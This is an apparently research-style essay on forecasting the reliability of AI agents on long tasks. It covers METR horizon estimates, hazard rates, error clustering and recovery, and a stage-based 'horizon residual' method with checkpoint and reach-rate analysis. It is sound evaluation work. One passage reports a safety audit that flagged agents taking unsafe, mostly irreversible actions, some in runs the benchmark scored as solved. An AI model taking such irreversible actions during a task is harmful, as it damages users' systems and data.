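If the failure rate is constant, a model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be 0.322 times its 50% horizon. METR estimates both horizons, so this ratio can be tested. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. Ord reasonably took that as agreement, given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, rather than about three times.

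The gap is much wider for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon on METR's older suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, from which the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes. Anyone who used the half-life model to decide which tasks the agent could complete four times out of five would have set the maximum task length more than three times too high.

One explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for whether the failure rate rises or falls. A value of 1 means a constant rate and a lower value means a falling one, and the best models came out between 0.6 and 0.9. In response, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), gave up the constant rate and concluded that agents' failure rates systematically fall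 during a task. ("Hazard rate" is the statistical term for the failure rate among runs that have not yet failed.)

Differences between tasks can produce the same gap even if the failure rate never changes within any of them. Suppose that, at every task length, an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and 18 hours on the other 60%. Its average success rate is

S(t) = 0.4 × 2^(−t/30) + 0.6 × 2^(−t/1080),

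with t in minutes. This curve crosses 80% at 28 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 46 minutes, almost exactly METR's two figures for Claude Opus 4.5. The early fall comes from the hard group. By the four-hour mark the agent fails nearly all of the hard tasks, so almost all the remaining successes are on easy ones and the curve flattens. No run became safer as it went on.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out which curves it could explain. If a curve of METR's type has an 80% horizon at most a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, tasks with constant but different failure rates could have produced it. For Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio is less than a tenth. The same curve could also come from tasks on which the failure rate rises as the agent works. METR runs each task at only one length, so a curve fitted across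 its tasks describes how success differs between short and long tasks. It doesn't show the failure rate within a run, so an evaluator can't use it to work out the chance that an agent that has completed four hours will get through the fifth without failing.

### What repeated runs can add

Zhao found a way to get some of the missing information from repeated runs of each task. If an agent has a constant failure rate on a task, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is

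(2^(−t/h))² = 2^(−2t/h),

which is also the chance that one run succeeds on an equally hard task twice as long. This holds for every value of h, so it also holds for the average over easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at every length. The curve for "both runs succeed" should therefore match the single-run curve at double the task length. If the failure rate falls during a task, the multiple is more than two. If the rate rises, the multiple is less than two.

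The multiple was not reliably above two in any of Zhao's main analyses of METR's data, so repeated runs do not support a falling rate. In the older release, it was reliably below two for all five leading models, with a median of about 1.3. In the newer release, it was reliably below two for only three of the five leading models for which Zhao could compare runs launched at different times, and for none of the ten when he used only tasks on which METR had timed people.

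A multiple below two means that repeated runs agree with each other more often than constant failure rates would allow. The agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. This could happen because errors build up within a run, or because a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for agents. METR's data fit both explanations. To tell them apart, someone would have to run the same task at several lengths, for example by stopping it at successive milestones, and repeat each version. The method also assumes that runs of a task are independent apart from the task's difficulty. Runs that share a faulty server or nearly identical model outputs will agree for reasons unrelated to the failure rate.

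### Whether one error leads to the next

Step-by-step records show more directly what happens inside a run. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected runs from software and computer-use benchmarks, mostly by models from 2025, with each step labelled correct or wrong. In software work, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong step. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

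Rahman and colleagues do not state whether these percentages include runs without mistakes, but their totals suggest that they do. The software runs contain 16,380 correct steps and 737 wrong ones. Applying the two percentages to those steps gives about 790 wrong next steps, close to the actual 737 (the estimate is slightly high because the last step of a run has no next step). The 259 runs that contained a mistake have far fewer correct steps, so the same calculation on those runs alone would give too few errors. The percentages leave out the science tasks in the same study, where the annotators marked only the first mistake.

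Clustered errors are less of a problem for pⁿ than they may seem. If the first error ends the agent's chances, later errors make no difference, and the relevant number is the error rate after a correct step. Counting all wrong steps would overestimate the risk. Across the software runs, 4.3% of all steps were wrong, compared with 3.0% of steps that followed a correct one. Over 30 steps, about the average run length, the 4.3% rate would leave 27% of runs free of mistakes, while the 3.0% rate would leave 40%.

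The actual share was 54%. Runs vary in length, which accounts for some of the difference, but mistakes are also concentrated in a minority of runs. The 40.4% may therefore not be an effect of the previous error. Suppose that nine runs in ten have a 1% chance of error at each step, the tenth has a 50% chance, and one error never affects the next. Pooling all the steps would still give an error rate of about 4% after a correct step and 43% after a wrong one, which is close to what Rahman and colleagues measured.

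Separating the effect of earlier errors from the effect of a long context requires changing the errors while keeping everything else the same. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by giving models a history of fixed length and varying how many of the earlier answers were wrong. Models made more mistakes when the history contained more errors, so context length alone can't explain the result. Larger models also showed the effect, though letting a model reason before it answered mitigated it. The task was deliberately simple and repetitive, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a coding agent, which can also damage the files it works on.

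Rahman and colleagues report some further evidence that errors lead to more errors. They had an AI model classify each mistake as new or as a consequence of an earlier one, and the share classified as new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Two AI judges agreed only moderately on this classification. The decline still fits Jin and colleagues' results on chains of bugs, where agents repaired later bugs less often in repositories that contained their own earlier edits.

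### Recovery from errors

The formula pⁿ treats the first error as final, but for many agents it isn't. In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, agents that made a mistake went on to solve the task 72% of the time, compared with 19% in computer use. They attribute the difference to feedback from the environment, because a failing test or an error message catches a programming mistake even if the agent's own reasoning has missed it. Agents in software work recovered in 76% of cases whether or not they had acknowledged the error. Rahman and colleagues call these comparisons directional because the samples are small.

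Counting wrong steps is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether a run succeeded. Of the software runs that solved the task, 44% contained a mistake, and in half of the software runs that failed, annotators could not identify a single step as the mistake.

A small extension of the model shows how much recovery can matter. Suppose an agent starts on track and has a 1% chance at each step of making an error that takes it off track. Nine in ten of these errors are repairable, and after one of them, each step has a 10% chance of putting the agent back on track. The other one in ten are permanent, like deleting the only copy of a file. The run succeeds if the agent is on track when it ends.

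| Steps in the run | pⁿ with a 1% error rate | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Recovery lets this agent run about ten times longer with the same chance of success. Over long runs, its success rate depends mainly on permanent errors, which happen only once in a thousand steps. Repairable errors matter less because, if the agent has avoided a permanent error, the chance that it is still fixing something when the run ends is at most about 8%, however long the run.

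A very short test can therefore make such an agent look worse than it is. The agent succeeds in 93% of the ten-step runs, and some of the failures are runs that end before it has finished a repair. Extrapolating to a hundred steps gives 0.93¹⁰, or about 50%, when the true rate is 84%. But a short test may also miss permanent errors, and if an evaluator then assumes that the agent can repair everything, the forecast for 1,000 steps will be far too high. Repairable and permanent errors therefore need separate counts. Permanent errors do occur in practice, and not only in failed runs. A safety audit by Rahman and colleagues flagged 65 unsafe actions, of which 75% were irreversible, and some were in runs that the benchmark scored as solved.

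### Success rates on longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues tested whether success falls as pⁿ predicts. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. Average success was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours and 52.1% on longer tasks.

They conclude that reliability falls faster than pⁿ because errors within a run tend to occur together. Their results only partly support this. They treated medium tasks as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks, so its predicted success rate on long ones was 0.758⁴, or 33%, but it solved 22.2%. Six of the ten models did worse than predicted on medium tasks, but only two did on long ones. Measured by the time humans take, medium tasks are more than twice as long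 as short ones, and long tasks are more than four times as long. Using those larger multiples would lower the predictions, and more of the models would then beat them.

The comparison depends heavily on the unit of length because human time is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. In Khanal and colleagues' pilot, document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of similar human length needed 15 to 25. The average score for partial completion fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. Evaluators therefore shouldn't apply a half-life measured on one type of work to another, even for the same agent.

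Their rankings also changed with task length. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B scored almost the same on short tasks (74.7% and 75.8%), but on the longest ones Llama solved 54.5% and Qwen 34.3%. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest score on short tasks, by a margin well within the sampling error, and dropped to fourth on the longest. Rankings could not change this way if each model had a fixed success rate per step and all models needed the same number of steps, because raising two success rates to the same power never changes which is larger. A company choosing between Llama and Qwen by their short-task scores could not have foreseen the 20-point difference on the longest tasks.

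Each length in that study had its own set of tasks, so difficulty may have changed along with length. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this with HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens existing tasks. It does this by inserting steps that the agent can't skip, such as permission checks in an operating system or filters in a database query, or by joining several independent tasks into one. Across more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude in four domains, success dropped sharply as tasks grew longer, but the length at which it dropped varied widely between domains. A simulated robot that could reliably move one cube might fail completely at a sequence of three moves, while web agents could easily handle a similar number of steps.

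Wang and colleagues also report that the causes of failure changed, with planning errors and forgotten constraints becoming dominant in longer tasks. If so, long runs pose problems that short runs hardly test, and the value of p from short runs leaves them out. An AI judge assigned the causes, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a pilot set of 40 runs.

Some declines are too abrupt to fit a smooth curve. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) had agents move objects between rooms and containers in a simulated puzzle, and varied how many of each the agents had to track. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, succeeded in every run with 5 things to track and in none with 20 or more. Near the point of collapse, its record of where things were usually went wrong about two steps before its first invalid move. The limit on run length was the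 same throughout, so the collapse came from the amount of information, not the number of steps. In real work the two often grow together. An agent that has been editing a repository for six hours has more changes to remember than after ten minutes, and a perfect score at ten minutes wouldn't show how many more it could track before failing.

### When extrapolation is defensible

Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether any general theory can predict the reliability of long-running agents. Forecasting one agent's reliability on one kind of work is a more modest goal. Such a forecast is most likely to work for jobs whose later steps resemble earlier ones, such as converting thousands of similar records, with a check after each record to stop errors from spreading. If the agent also starts each record in a fresh session, the later steps are nearly the same as those tested in the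 short run. A six-hour software project meets few of these conditions.

The evaluator also has to decide what to average. Suppose that an agent has a 99% chance of getting through an hour's work in one type of repository and 50% in another, and that half its jobs are in each. Its average over one-hour runs is 74.5%, and raising that to the fourth power gives 31% for four hours. This is correct if every hour brings a repository chosen at random. If each job stays in one repository for all four hours, the right calculation is to extrapolate for each type separately and then average:

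(0.99⁴ + 0.5⁴) / 2 = 51%.

Lasting differences between tasks therefore make a pooled forecast too low for longer runs. They also make the forecast too high when someone uses a 50% horizon to estimate the length at which an agent is very reliable, as the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 showed.

Even when the formula is right, small errors in p grow quickly as runs get longer. About 750 ten-step runs with a 98% success rate give a range of 97% to 99% for p. The forecast for 100 steps is then 82%, with a range of 74% to 90%. For 1,000 steps it is 13%, with a range of 5% to 37%, which is too wide for most decisions. These ranges cover only sampling error, not a failure rate that changes later in the run or rare situations that none of the short runs entered.

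A forecast is much more credible if the evaluator has tested it at a run length not used to make it. For example, the evaluator could measure success at 10, 20 and 40 steps, predict the rate at 160, and then do a few dozen runs of that length. If the agent does clearly worse than predicted, the assumption of a constant rate has already failed, and there is no reason to trust it at 1,000 steps. For a job made of distinct stages, the evaluator can similarly compare the success rate on the full run with the product of the success rates on the separate stages. The horizon residual expresses the gap between them as a single number.

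## Comparing a full run with the prediction from its stages

An agent that completes four repairs in a row only 10% of the time may get worse as it goes along, or it may simply have four chances to fail. To tell these apart, Peng and colleagues propose testing the agent on each stage separately, combining the results into a prediction for the whole task, and comparing it with full runs. Their position paper describes this procedure, but they did not carry it out, so the evidence on how it works comes from other studies that have done parts of it.

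### Declaring stages, checkpoints and budgets

The evaluator first divides the task into stages and writes down what counts as passing each one. For a database migration, the stages might be changing the data model, updating the interface and passing the integration tests. Dividing the task by a fixed number of turns or tool calls would work poorly, because a long series of actions may change very little. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which the agent's only changes outside itself were renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person.

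The evaluator then has to define a checkpoint for each stage, declaring its files, visible history, information and budget. The evaluator also has to decide what to do when the agent solves an earlier stage correctly but differently from the reference solution. The model, prompt, tools and memory must be the same in the stage tests and the full run, because changing any of them would change the agent under test. Peng and colleagues want all this settled before the first run, so that evaluators can't choose the division into stages that gives the result they prefer.

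Budgets alone can create a gap between the full run and the prediction. If an agent gets 40 actions for each of four repairs but only 100 for the whole job, it may fail the full run just because it has fewer actions. A gap can remain even when the totals are equal. Suppose three repairs take 20 actions each and the fourth takes 60. With 40 actions per repair, the agent always fails the fourth, so the predicted success rate is zero. With 160 actions to divide freely among the repairs, it finishes the job in 120. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend two comparisons where possible, one with equal budgets per stage and one with equal totals. The size of the budget matters too. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows that raising the limit on computing changes both an agent's measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

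### Composing the prediction

Let qᵢ be the probability that the agent passes stage i from its checkpoint, with all the earlier stages already complete. If the task has one fixed path and requires every stage, the predicted success rate is

P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

For four repairs at 80% each, this gives 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%.

The formula resembles pⁿ, but the stages can have different success rates and their failures don't have to be independent. The prediction is correct if the checkpoints reproduce the states, including the history, in which successful runs arrive at each stage. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) rely on a related assumption when they use tests from prepared states to put an upper limit on the chance that an agent completes a dangerous task. They call it the transport assumption and point out that these tests cannot check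 it.

Each qᵢ has to be the success rate among runs where the earlier stages succeeded. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) studies agents that work out value-added tax in five subtasks, where a wrong classification can also cause errors in the later decisions about jurisdiction, rate and exemption. Suppose the agent misclassifies 20% of cases, gets everything else wrong in those cases, and makes no other mistakes. Each subtask then has an 80% success rate, and multiplying the five rates predicts that 33% of cases will be completely right. The agent gets 80% completely right, because every later subtask succeeds when the classification is correct.

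If the benchmark contains several tasks, the evaluator should multiply within each task before averaging, as when extrapolating from short runs.

### The horizon residual and its uncertainty

The horizon residual compares the prediction with the success rate in full runs:

horizon residual = ln(P_expected / P_observed).

The residual is zero when the predicted and observed rates agree, positive when the agent succeeds less often than predicted, and negative when it succeeds more often. In the four-repair example, a predicted rate of 41% and an observed rate of 10% give ln(0.41/0.10) ≈ 1.41, so the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. A prediction of 4.1% and an observed rate of 1% would give the same residual, so an evaluator should report both rates alongside it.

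Peng and colleagues give an approximate variance for the residual:

Σ (1 − qᵢ)/(mᵢqᵢ) + (1 − P_observed)/(m₀P_observed),

where mᵢ is the number of trials of stage i and m₀ is the number of full runs. With 50 trials of each repair and 50 full runs, each repair contributes 0.005 and the full runs contribute 0.18. The total is 0.20, for a standard error of about 0.45. A 95% range for the residual then runs from about 0.5 to 2.3, so the agent might succeed anywhere from 1.7 to 10 times less often than predicted. That is fair evidence of a gap but a poor measurement of its size.

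Nine-tenths of this variance comes from the full runs, of which only about five succeed. Adding 150 full runs would cut the standard error to about 0.25, while adding 150 trials to each of the four stages would cut it only to 0.43.

The approximation assumes that all the trials are independent, but stage tests and full runs often use the same tasks. The resulting positive correlation between stage and full-run results makes the formula overstate the variance, because the residual is the difference between two logarithms, and a difference varies less when both parts rise and fall together. Peng and colleagues say that this correlation makes the formula understate the variance. The formula can understate it for a different reason, which is that repeating a few tasks many times provides less information than running the same number of different tasks. They recommend recalculating the residual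 many times from random resamples of whole tasks, which handles both effects.

The residual is unstable when success is rare. If the true success rate in full runs is 1%, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 runs succeeds, and the calculated residual is then infinite. Evaluators need to choose tasks that the agent has a reasonable chance of completing and decide in advance how to treat a result with no successes.

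Grading errors can also change a small residual. If the tests wrongly reject 5% of correct work, and the evaluator applies them after each of four stages but only once to a full run, the prediction falls by 19% and the observed rate by 5%. This lowers the residual by 0.15. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which an AI reviewer disagreed with hand-written tests on 1.4% of runs and with tests taken from the projects' own code changes on 32.4%.

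### Finding the stage where the gap appears

If the evaluator can also grade each stage during the full runs, the residual splits into one term per stage. Let rᵢ be the success rate at stage i among full runs that passed every earlier stage. The observed rate is the product of these, so

horizon residual = Σ ln(qᵢ/rᵢ).

Peng and colleagues illustrate this with terms of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 for the four repairs. Those terms correspond to the following success rates:

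| Repair | Success when tested separately | Success in full runs that get this far | Term | Full runs that get this far, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 0.2 | 50 |
| 2 | 80% | 49% | 0.5 | 33 |
| 3 | 80% | 44% | 0.6 | 16 |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 0.1 | 7 |

The gap is largest at the third repair, but an earlier repair may have caused it. The agent's first repair might have left out a supporting change that only the third one needs. An evaluator could check this by correcting the first repair in the agent's own repository and then rerunning the third. Only about seven runs in the table reach the fourth repair, so there is little data from that point on.

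Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) did an early version of this breakdown in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*. They joined 1,200 pairs of school maths questions so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. Most of the models, all from 2024 or earlier, solved fewer pairs than the product of their success rates on the separate questions predicted. Some of the loss can't have come from earlier errors, because several models got even the first question wrong more often when another question followed it in the prompt. Models also often got the second question wrong after getting the first right. Extra text alone doesn't explain most of the difficulty, because models lost little accuracy when both questions were in the prompt but the second didn't use the answer to the first.

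Without grading at each stage, it is easy to blame the wrong stage for a failure. In most of its failures on the security tasks in *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash had never reached the state it was supposed to reuse, although it appeared to be bad at reusing it.

The breakdown covers only runs that have passed every stage so far, so it misses damage that follows a failed stage. In Jin and colleagues' chains of bugs, whole-chain success was 20% from corrected code and 17% from the agents' own code. Using the first figure as the prediction and the second as the observed rate gives a residual of only about 0.16, even though success per bug dropped much more. Someone whose agent will carry on after failures needs the success rate per job as well as the residual.

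### When multiplying the stages gives the wrong prediction

The product assumes that the agent gets one attempt at each stage. If it can retry each failed repair once, with the same 80% chance, its success rate per repair becomes 96% and the prediction for all four rises from 41% to 85%. If it can only restart the whole job once, the prediction is 65%. An observed rate of 60% would give a residual of −0.38 against the plain product, 0.35 against the prediction with a retry for each repair, and 0.08 against the prediction with one restart. The prediction therefore has to include the retry rules. These figures assume that the outcome of a retry is independent of the first attempt, which is wrong if the agent failed because it doesn't understand the bug.

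How much progress a failure erases can matter even more over many attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a test in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Under their assumptions, if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, we can be 97.5% confident from these results that its chance of completing the task stays at or below 1% for at least 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, that limit holds for only 10 attempts.

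Agents can also recover from a bad stage or fail to combine good ones. *Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark of scientific imaging tasks, checked agents' plans and their separate pieces of code as well as the finished program. When the plan and the code were both correct, 5 of 7 tasks succeeded, and the other two failed because the pieces didn't fit together. When both were wrong, 3 of 22 tasks still succeeded. The samples are small, but they show that a prediction based only on planning and coding would leave out integration and recovery.

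Stage-based forecasts of agents' abilities are older than the horizon residual. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) examined a method that uses milestones to estimate the rate of rare successes. Its estimates varied less than those from full runs alone, but they were biased. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, they can be lower than the true success rate.

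Checkpoints may also fail to fit together. Suppose an agent changing a data model chooses the maintainers' design 60% of the time and an equally valid design of its own 40% of the time. It then updates the interface successfully in 90% of attempts from the maintainers' design and 60% from its own. An evaluator who tests the interface stage only from the maintainers' code would use 90%, but the correct figure is

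0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 78%.

For tasks like this, Peng and colleagues recommend a checkpoint simulator. The evaluator tests the agent from several kinds of state and records whether each trial passes and which state it leads to. A program then uses those results to simulate many runs, including retries, recoveries and alternative designs. This requires many more trials than the product, because the evaluator needs results from every important kind of state. The simulation will be wrong if later success depends on something the recorded states leave out, such as a misleading note in the conversation.

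### What each starting state tests

The choice of checkpoint determines what the prediction means. For the third of four repairs, an evaluator might choose among these:

- A fresh context gives the agent an empty conversation. The test shows whether it can do the repair without the text of its earlier work.
- A repaired state replaces the agent's earlier edits with verified ones, so the test leaves out any damage from its own work.
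- Retained history keeps the conversation from the earlier repairs. This suits a forecast for deployment, where the agent will have to work with a long record.
- A revealed subgoal tells the agent which repair comes next. In the full run it may have to work that out for itself, so the stage test can be easier even if the files and conversation are identical.

These choices can occur together, for instance when an evaluator both clears the conversation and repairs the files.

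A test can retain an agent's history by saving a real run and continuing it from a point partway through. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) does this several times from the same point and averages the outcomes. At some points the agent takes the same next action every time, so these repeats don't show what would happen after a different action. In those cases, the method substitutes a different action and continues from there.

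*SWE-Residual* (2026) defines a similarly named but narrower measure, the "Residual Gap", as the success rate from a clean start minus the rate on the same task from a state left by earlier work. Qwen-3.8-Flash, for example, scored 51.1% from clean starts and 30.6% from inherited ones. The gap measures the effect of the starting state, but it does not combine results from separate stages to predict the success rate of a full run.

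### Testing explanations for the gap

A residual of 1.41 could come from a cluttered conversation, damaged files, poor planning or the agent's failure to check its work, and the number alone doesn't show which. To test one explanation, the evaluator changes that factor and keeps the rest the same. Suppose that clearing the conversation after each repair raises success in full runs from 10% to 30%. If the stage tests already used a fresh context, the prediction is still 41% and the residual falls to 0.31. That would be good evidence that the accumulated conversation was lowering the success rate, but it wouldn't show how. If an intervention also changes the stage tests, the evaluator has to measure them again and make a new prediction.

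Comparing runs that happened to differ gives much weaker evidence. In SWE-Marathon, the agent compressed its conversation partway through 71 runs, and none of them succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compression may have removed something the agent needed, or it may have happened mostly in runs that were already long and failing. Only an experiment that assigns compression to otherwise similar runs can distinguish between these explanations.

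The evaluator should also repeat the calculation with other reasonable ways of dividing the task. If the whole task counts as one stage, the prediction comes from full runs and the true residual is always zero. With a finer division, problems that arise between stages can appear in the residual instead of the stage tests. For example, if the agent completes the third and fourth repairs together 50% of the time, treating them as one stage lowers the prediction from 41% to 32% and the residual from 1.41 to 1.16.

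Different checkpoints could give residuals with opposite signs. Peng and colleagues would accept a conclusion only if the sign is the same across all the divisions and checkpoints chosen in advance, and would otherwise report the range. They say it would count against their proposal if the signs remained unstable, the checkpoints took too many resources to build, or the residuals added nothing to a simple comparison of continuous and reset runs.

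### A 20-part task where agents beat the prediction

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a full application so far. It tested 19 models on jobs that involve sending requests to online services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. The models did the parts separately and in chains of up to 20. For two-part chains, the product of the separate success rates almost exactly matched the observed rate of about 84%. For nine 20-part chains, the product was 41.4%, but the agents succeeded 74.4% of the time, a residual of −0.59.

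Wan and colleagues left out two other 20-part chains that no model ever solved. Including them lowers the observed rate to 60.9%. Even if the prediction for both had been 100%, the average prediction over all eleven chains would be 52%, so the residual would still be negative.

A bigger problem is that the product estimates the chance of success on all 20 parts, but a chain can pass without completing them all. It needs only the correct final answer and state, along with any earlier steps the grader requires. Successful runs used a median of only 14 tool calls, so many probably skipped some parts. This difference can matter a lot. In *R-Horizon* (2025), models given sequences of linked problems got the last answer right far more often than they got every answer right, even though the last problem was supposed to depend on the earlier ones.

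Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their grading affects the result, but they also think that success on one part of a chain tends to go with success on the others. They calculated the prediction separately for each model and each simulated service, so differences between models or between services can't explain the gap. Their result is good evidence against using the plain product to forecast scores on this benchmark. It doesn't show how much better the agents perform in a long run than in short ones, because work that passes in one test may fail in the other. Grading every part during the full runs would help separate the two explanations for the gap.

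Peng and colleagues reviewed nine earlier studies and found none that carried out the whole procedure. Wan and colleagues add a prediction from separately tested parts and compare it with full runs, but they don't test interventions or other ways of dividing the chains. No later study appears to have carried out the whole procedure either. Peng and colleagues suggest starting with a benchmark that already keeps an agent's work from one stage to the next, and reusing its published stages where possible.

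## Checking whether the agent reaches the situation being tested

A test that starts from a checkpoint measures what an agent does from that point, but not how often it would have reached that point by itself. Suppose a company wants to know whether an agent can repair a damaged database. The evaluator prepares a server with the damaged database, an intact backup and the restore program already open, and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs. In real use, the agent would first have to notice the damage, rule out other causes and find the backup. If it usually restarts the server and reports that everything is fine, it will rarely use the skill that the test measured.

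### Reach rate and success after reaching

Full runs show how often the agent gets that far. Suppose the evaluator does 100 of them from an ordinary start, and the agent finds the backup in 20 and restores the database in 18 of those 20. If it can't succeed without the backup, then

overall success = reach rate × success after reaching = 20/100 × 18/20 = 18%.

Starting every run at the backup sets the reach rate to 100%, so the test measures only the second factor.

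Developers need both the reach rate and the restore rate to know what to improve. If this agent restored the database every time it found the backup, its overall success would rise from 18% to 20%. If it found the backup twice as often, its overall success would rise to 36%, provided the additional cases were no harder. Another agent might find the backup in 90% of runs and restore the database in 20% of those. It would also score 18%, but its developers should work on restoring the database.

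The product is too low if the agent can succeed some other way. If it rebuilt the data from log files in 10 of the 80 runs where it never found the backup, its overall success rate would be 28%. An evaluator should therefore separately count the runs that succeed without reaching the situation, instead of assuming there are none.

Success after reaching is also the hardest of these numbers to measure precisely, because it comes from the fewest runs. With 18 successes out of 20, the 95% range is 68% to 99%. If 20% of full runs find the backup, getting 100 that do would take about 500 runs. Starting at the backup needs far fewer runs, but may not estimate the same quantity.

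### Why the runs that get there may be the easier ones

The 20 runs that found the backup are not a random sample of the 100. They may have been on simpler servers, where both finding and restoring the backup are easier:

| Servers | Runs | Find the backup | Restore the database | Success after reaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| Complex | 80 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 20 | 18 | 90% |

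If the evaluator started one run at the backup on each of the 100 servers, and the agent did as well on each type as in the table, it would succeed on 20 + 40 = 60 servers. This 60% success rate covers all servers, while the 90% covers only those where the agent reaches the backup by itself. Multiplying the 20% reach rate by the 60% would give 12% overall, which is too low. As with separate stages, the evaluator has to multiply the reach rate by the success rate within each type of server and then average the results.

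How an agent reaches the situation can matter as well as the difficulty. An agent that found the backup itself may have read logs that show which tables are damaged, giving it an advantage over one that starts with the backup already found. The agent that searched may also have used most of its time or broken something along the way.

*Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, a 2024 post about estimating agents' success rates, describes a test of an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent had to modify a small program, run it and revise it based on the output. It passed the first part in only 7 of 100 trials, and all seven solutions were poor. Testing the second part from those solutions gave an estimated overall success rate of 0.1%, while starting from a human-written solution gave 4.3%. Both estimates used the same result for the first part, so the whole difference came from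 the second part's starting state.

The post treats the 1% success rate in full runs as the true value and concludes that one estimate was too low and the other too high. But that 1% is a single success in 100 runs, which is compatible with any true rate from 0.03% to 5.4%, and both estimates fall within that range. The experiment shows that the choice of starting state can change the estimate by a factor of several dozen, but not which state gave the more accurate estimate.

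An evaluator can check for a selection effect by helping the agent reach the situation on tasks where it normally gets stuck beforehand. If the agent then succeeds as often as it does on tasks where it needed no help, the runs that reach the situation unaided are probably not much easier than the others.

### A memory test that mostly measured discovery

*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reaching the situation being tested from succeeding in it, for agents that work on small simulated networks. It defines a gating checkpoint as the earliest point at which an agent has the information it needs to use the skill under test. An agent passes this checkpoint only if the information appears in output it has received, such as a reply from a service, so attempting the right action isn't enough.

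Where the evaluator puts the gate affects both factors. In a memory test, a gate that requires the agent to use the remembered value correctly would come too late, because agents that had forgotten the value would count as never having reached the situation, and nearly all the others would succeed.

In the main task, the agent has to find a value that the test generates, carry out 2, 8 or 20 required actions, and then use the value to get the final result. The three versions are meant to differ only in the number of actions. The agent reaches the gating checkpoint when it sees the value.

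Shao and colleagues first ran each model 15 times, five times on each version. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed every run, and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed five. Flash encountered the value in only six runs, including the five it completed, so nine of its ten failures provide no evidence about its memory.

These runs don't show how memory depends on length either. Flash saw the value in one short run, one medium run and four long ones, and Pro never failed, so there was almost nothing to compare. The later, larger experiments used only the version with 8 actions.

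After reading the records of failed runs, Shao and colleagues suspected that Flash was often trying the wrong kind of connection and so never found the value. A record shows what an agent did, but not what it would have done with better information. They therefore set up an experiment with 92 new seeds, which are numbers that fix the generated details of the environment. For each seed, they ran the agent under three conditions:

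- With targeted help, it received a message explaining which services accepted which kind of connection. The message did not reveal the value, where to find it or where to use it.
- With a placebo, it received a message of the same length that contained nothing useful for the task.
- In the baseline runs, it received no extra message.

The help message and the placebo both arrived after the agent's second completed command. Comparing them separates the effect of the information from the effect of an interruption. The group fixed the messages, the order of the runs and the main analysis in advance. Seven runs failed for technical reasons, five of them placebo runs, which left 87 complete pairs.

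Flash saw the value in 65.5% of placebo runs and 95.4% of runs with help. The two conditions gave different results on 32 seeds, and on 29 of those Flash saw the value only with help. If the help had made no difference, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 3 in a million.

The same data provide a check for selection. Of the 83 runs that saw the value with help, 82 completed the task. In 29 of those 83, the run without help on the same seed did not see the value, and at most one of these 29 can have failed. Runs that needed help therefore did about as well after seeing the value as runs that didn't. However, the seeds change only generated details, so these environments probably differ much less than real servers do.

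### The same help with a newer model

Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, keeping the seeds, messages and limits the same. These are the results for complete pairs:

| Model and message | Saw the value | Succeeded after seeing it | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, placebo | 57 of 87 (65.5%) | 56 of 57 (98.2%) | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, help | 83 of 87 (95.4%) | 82 of 83 (98.8%) | 94.3% |
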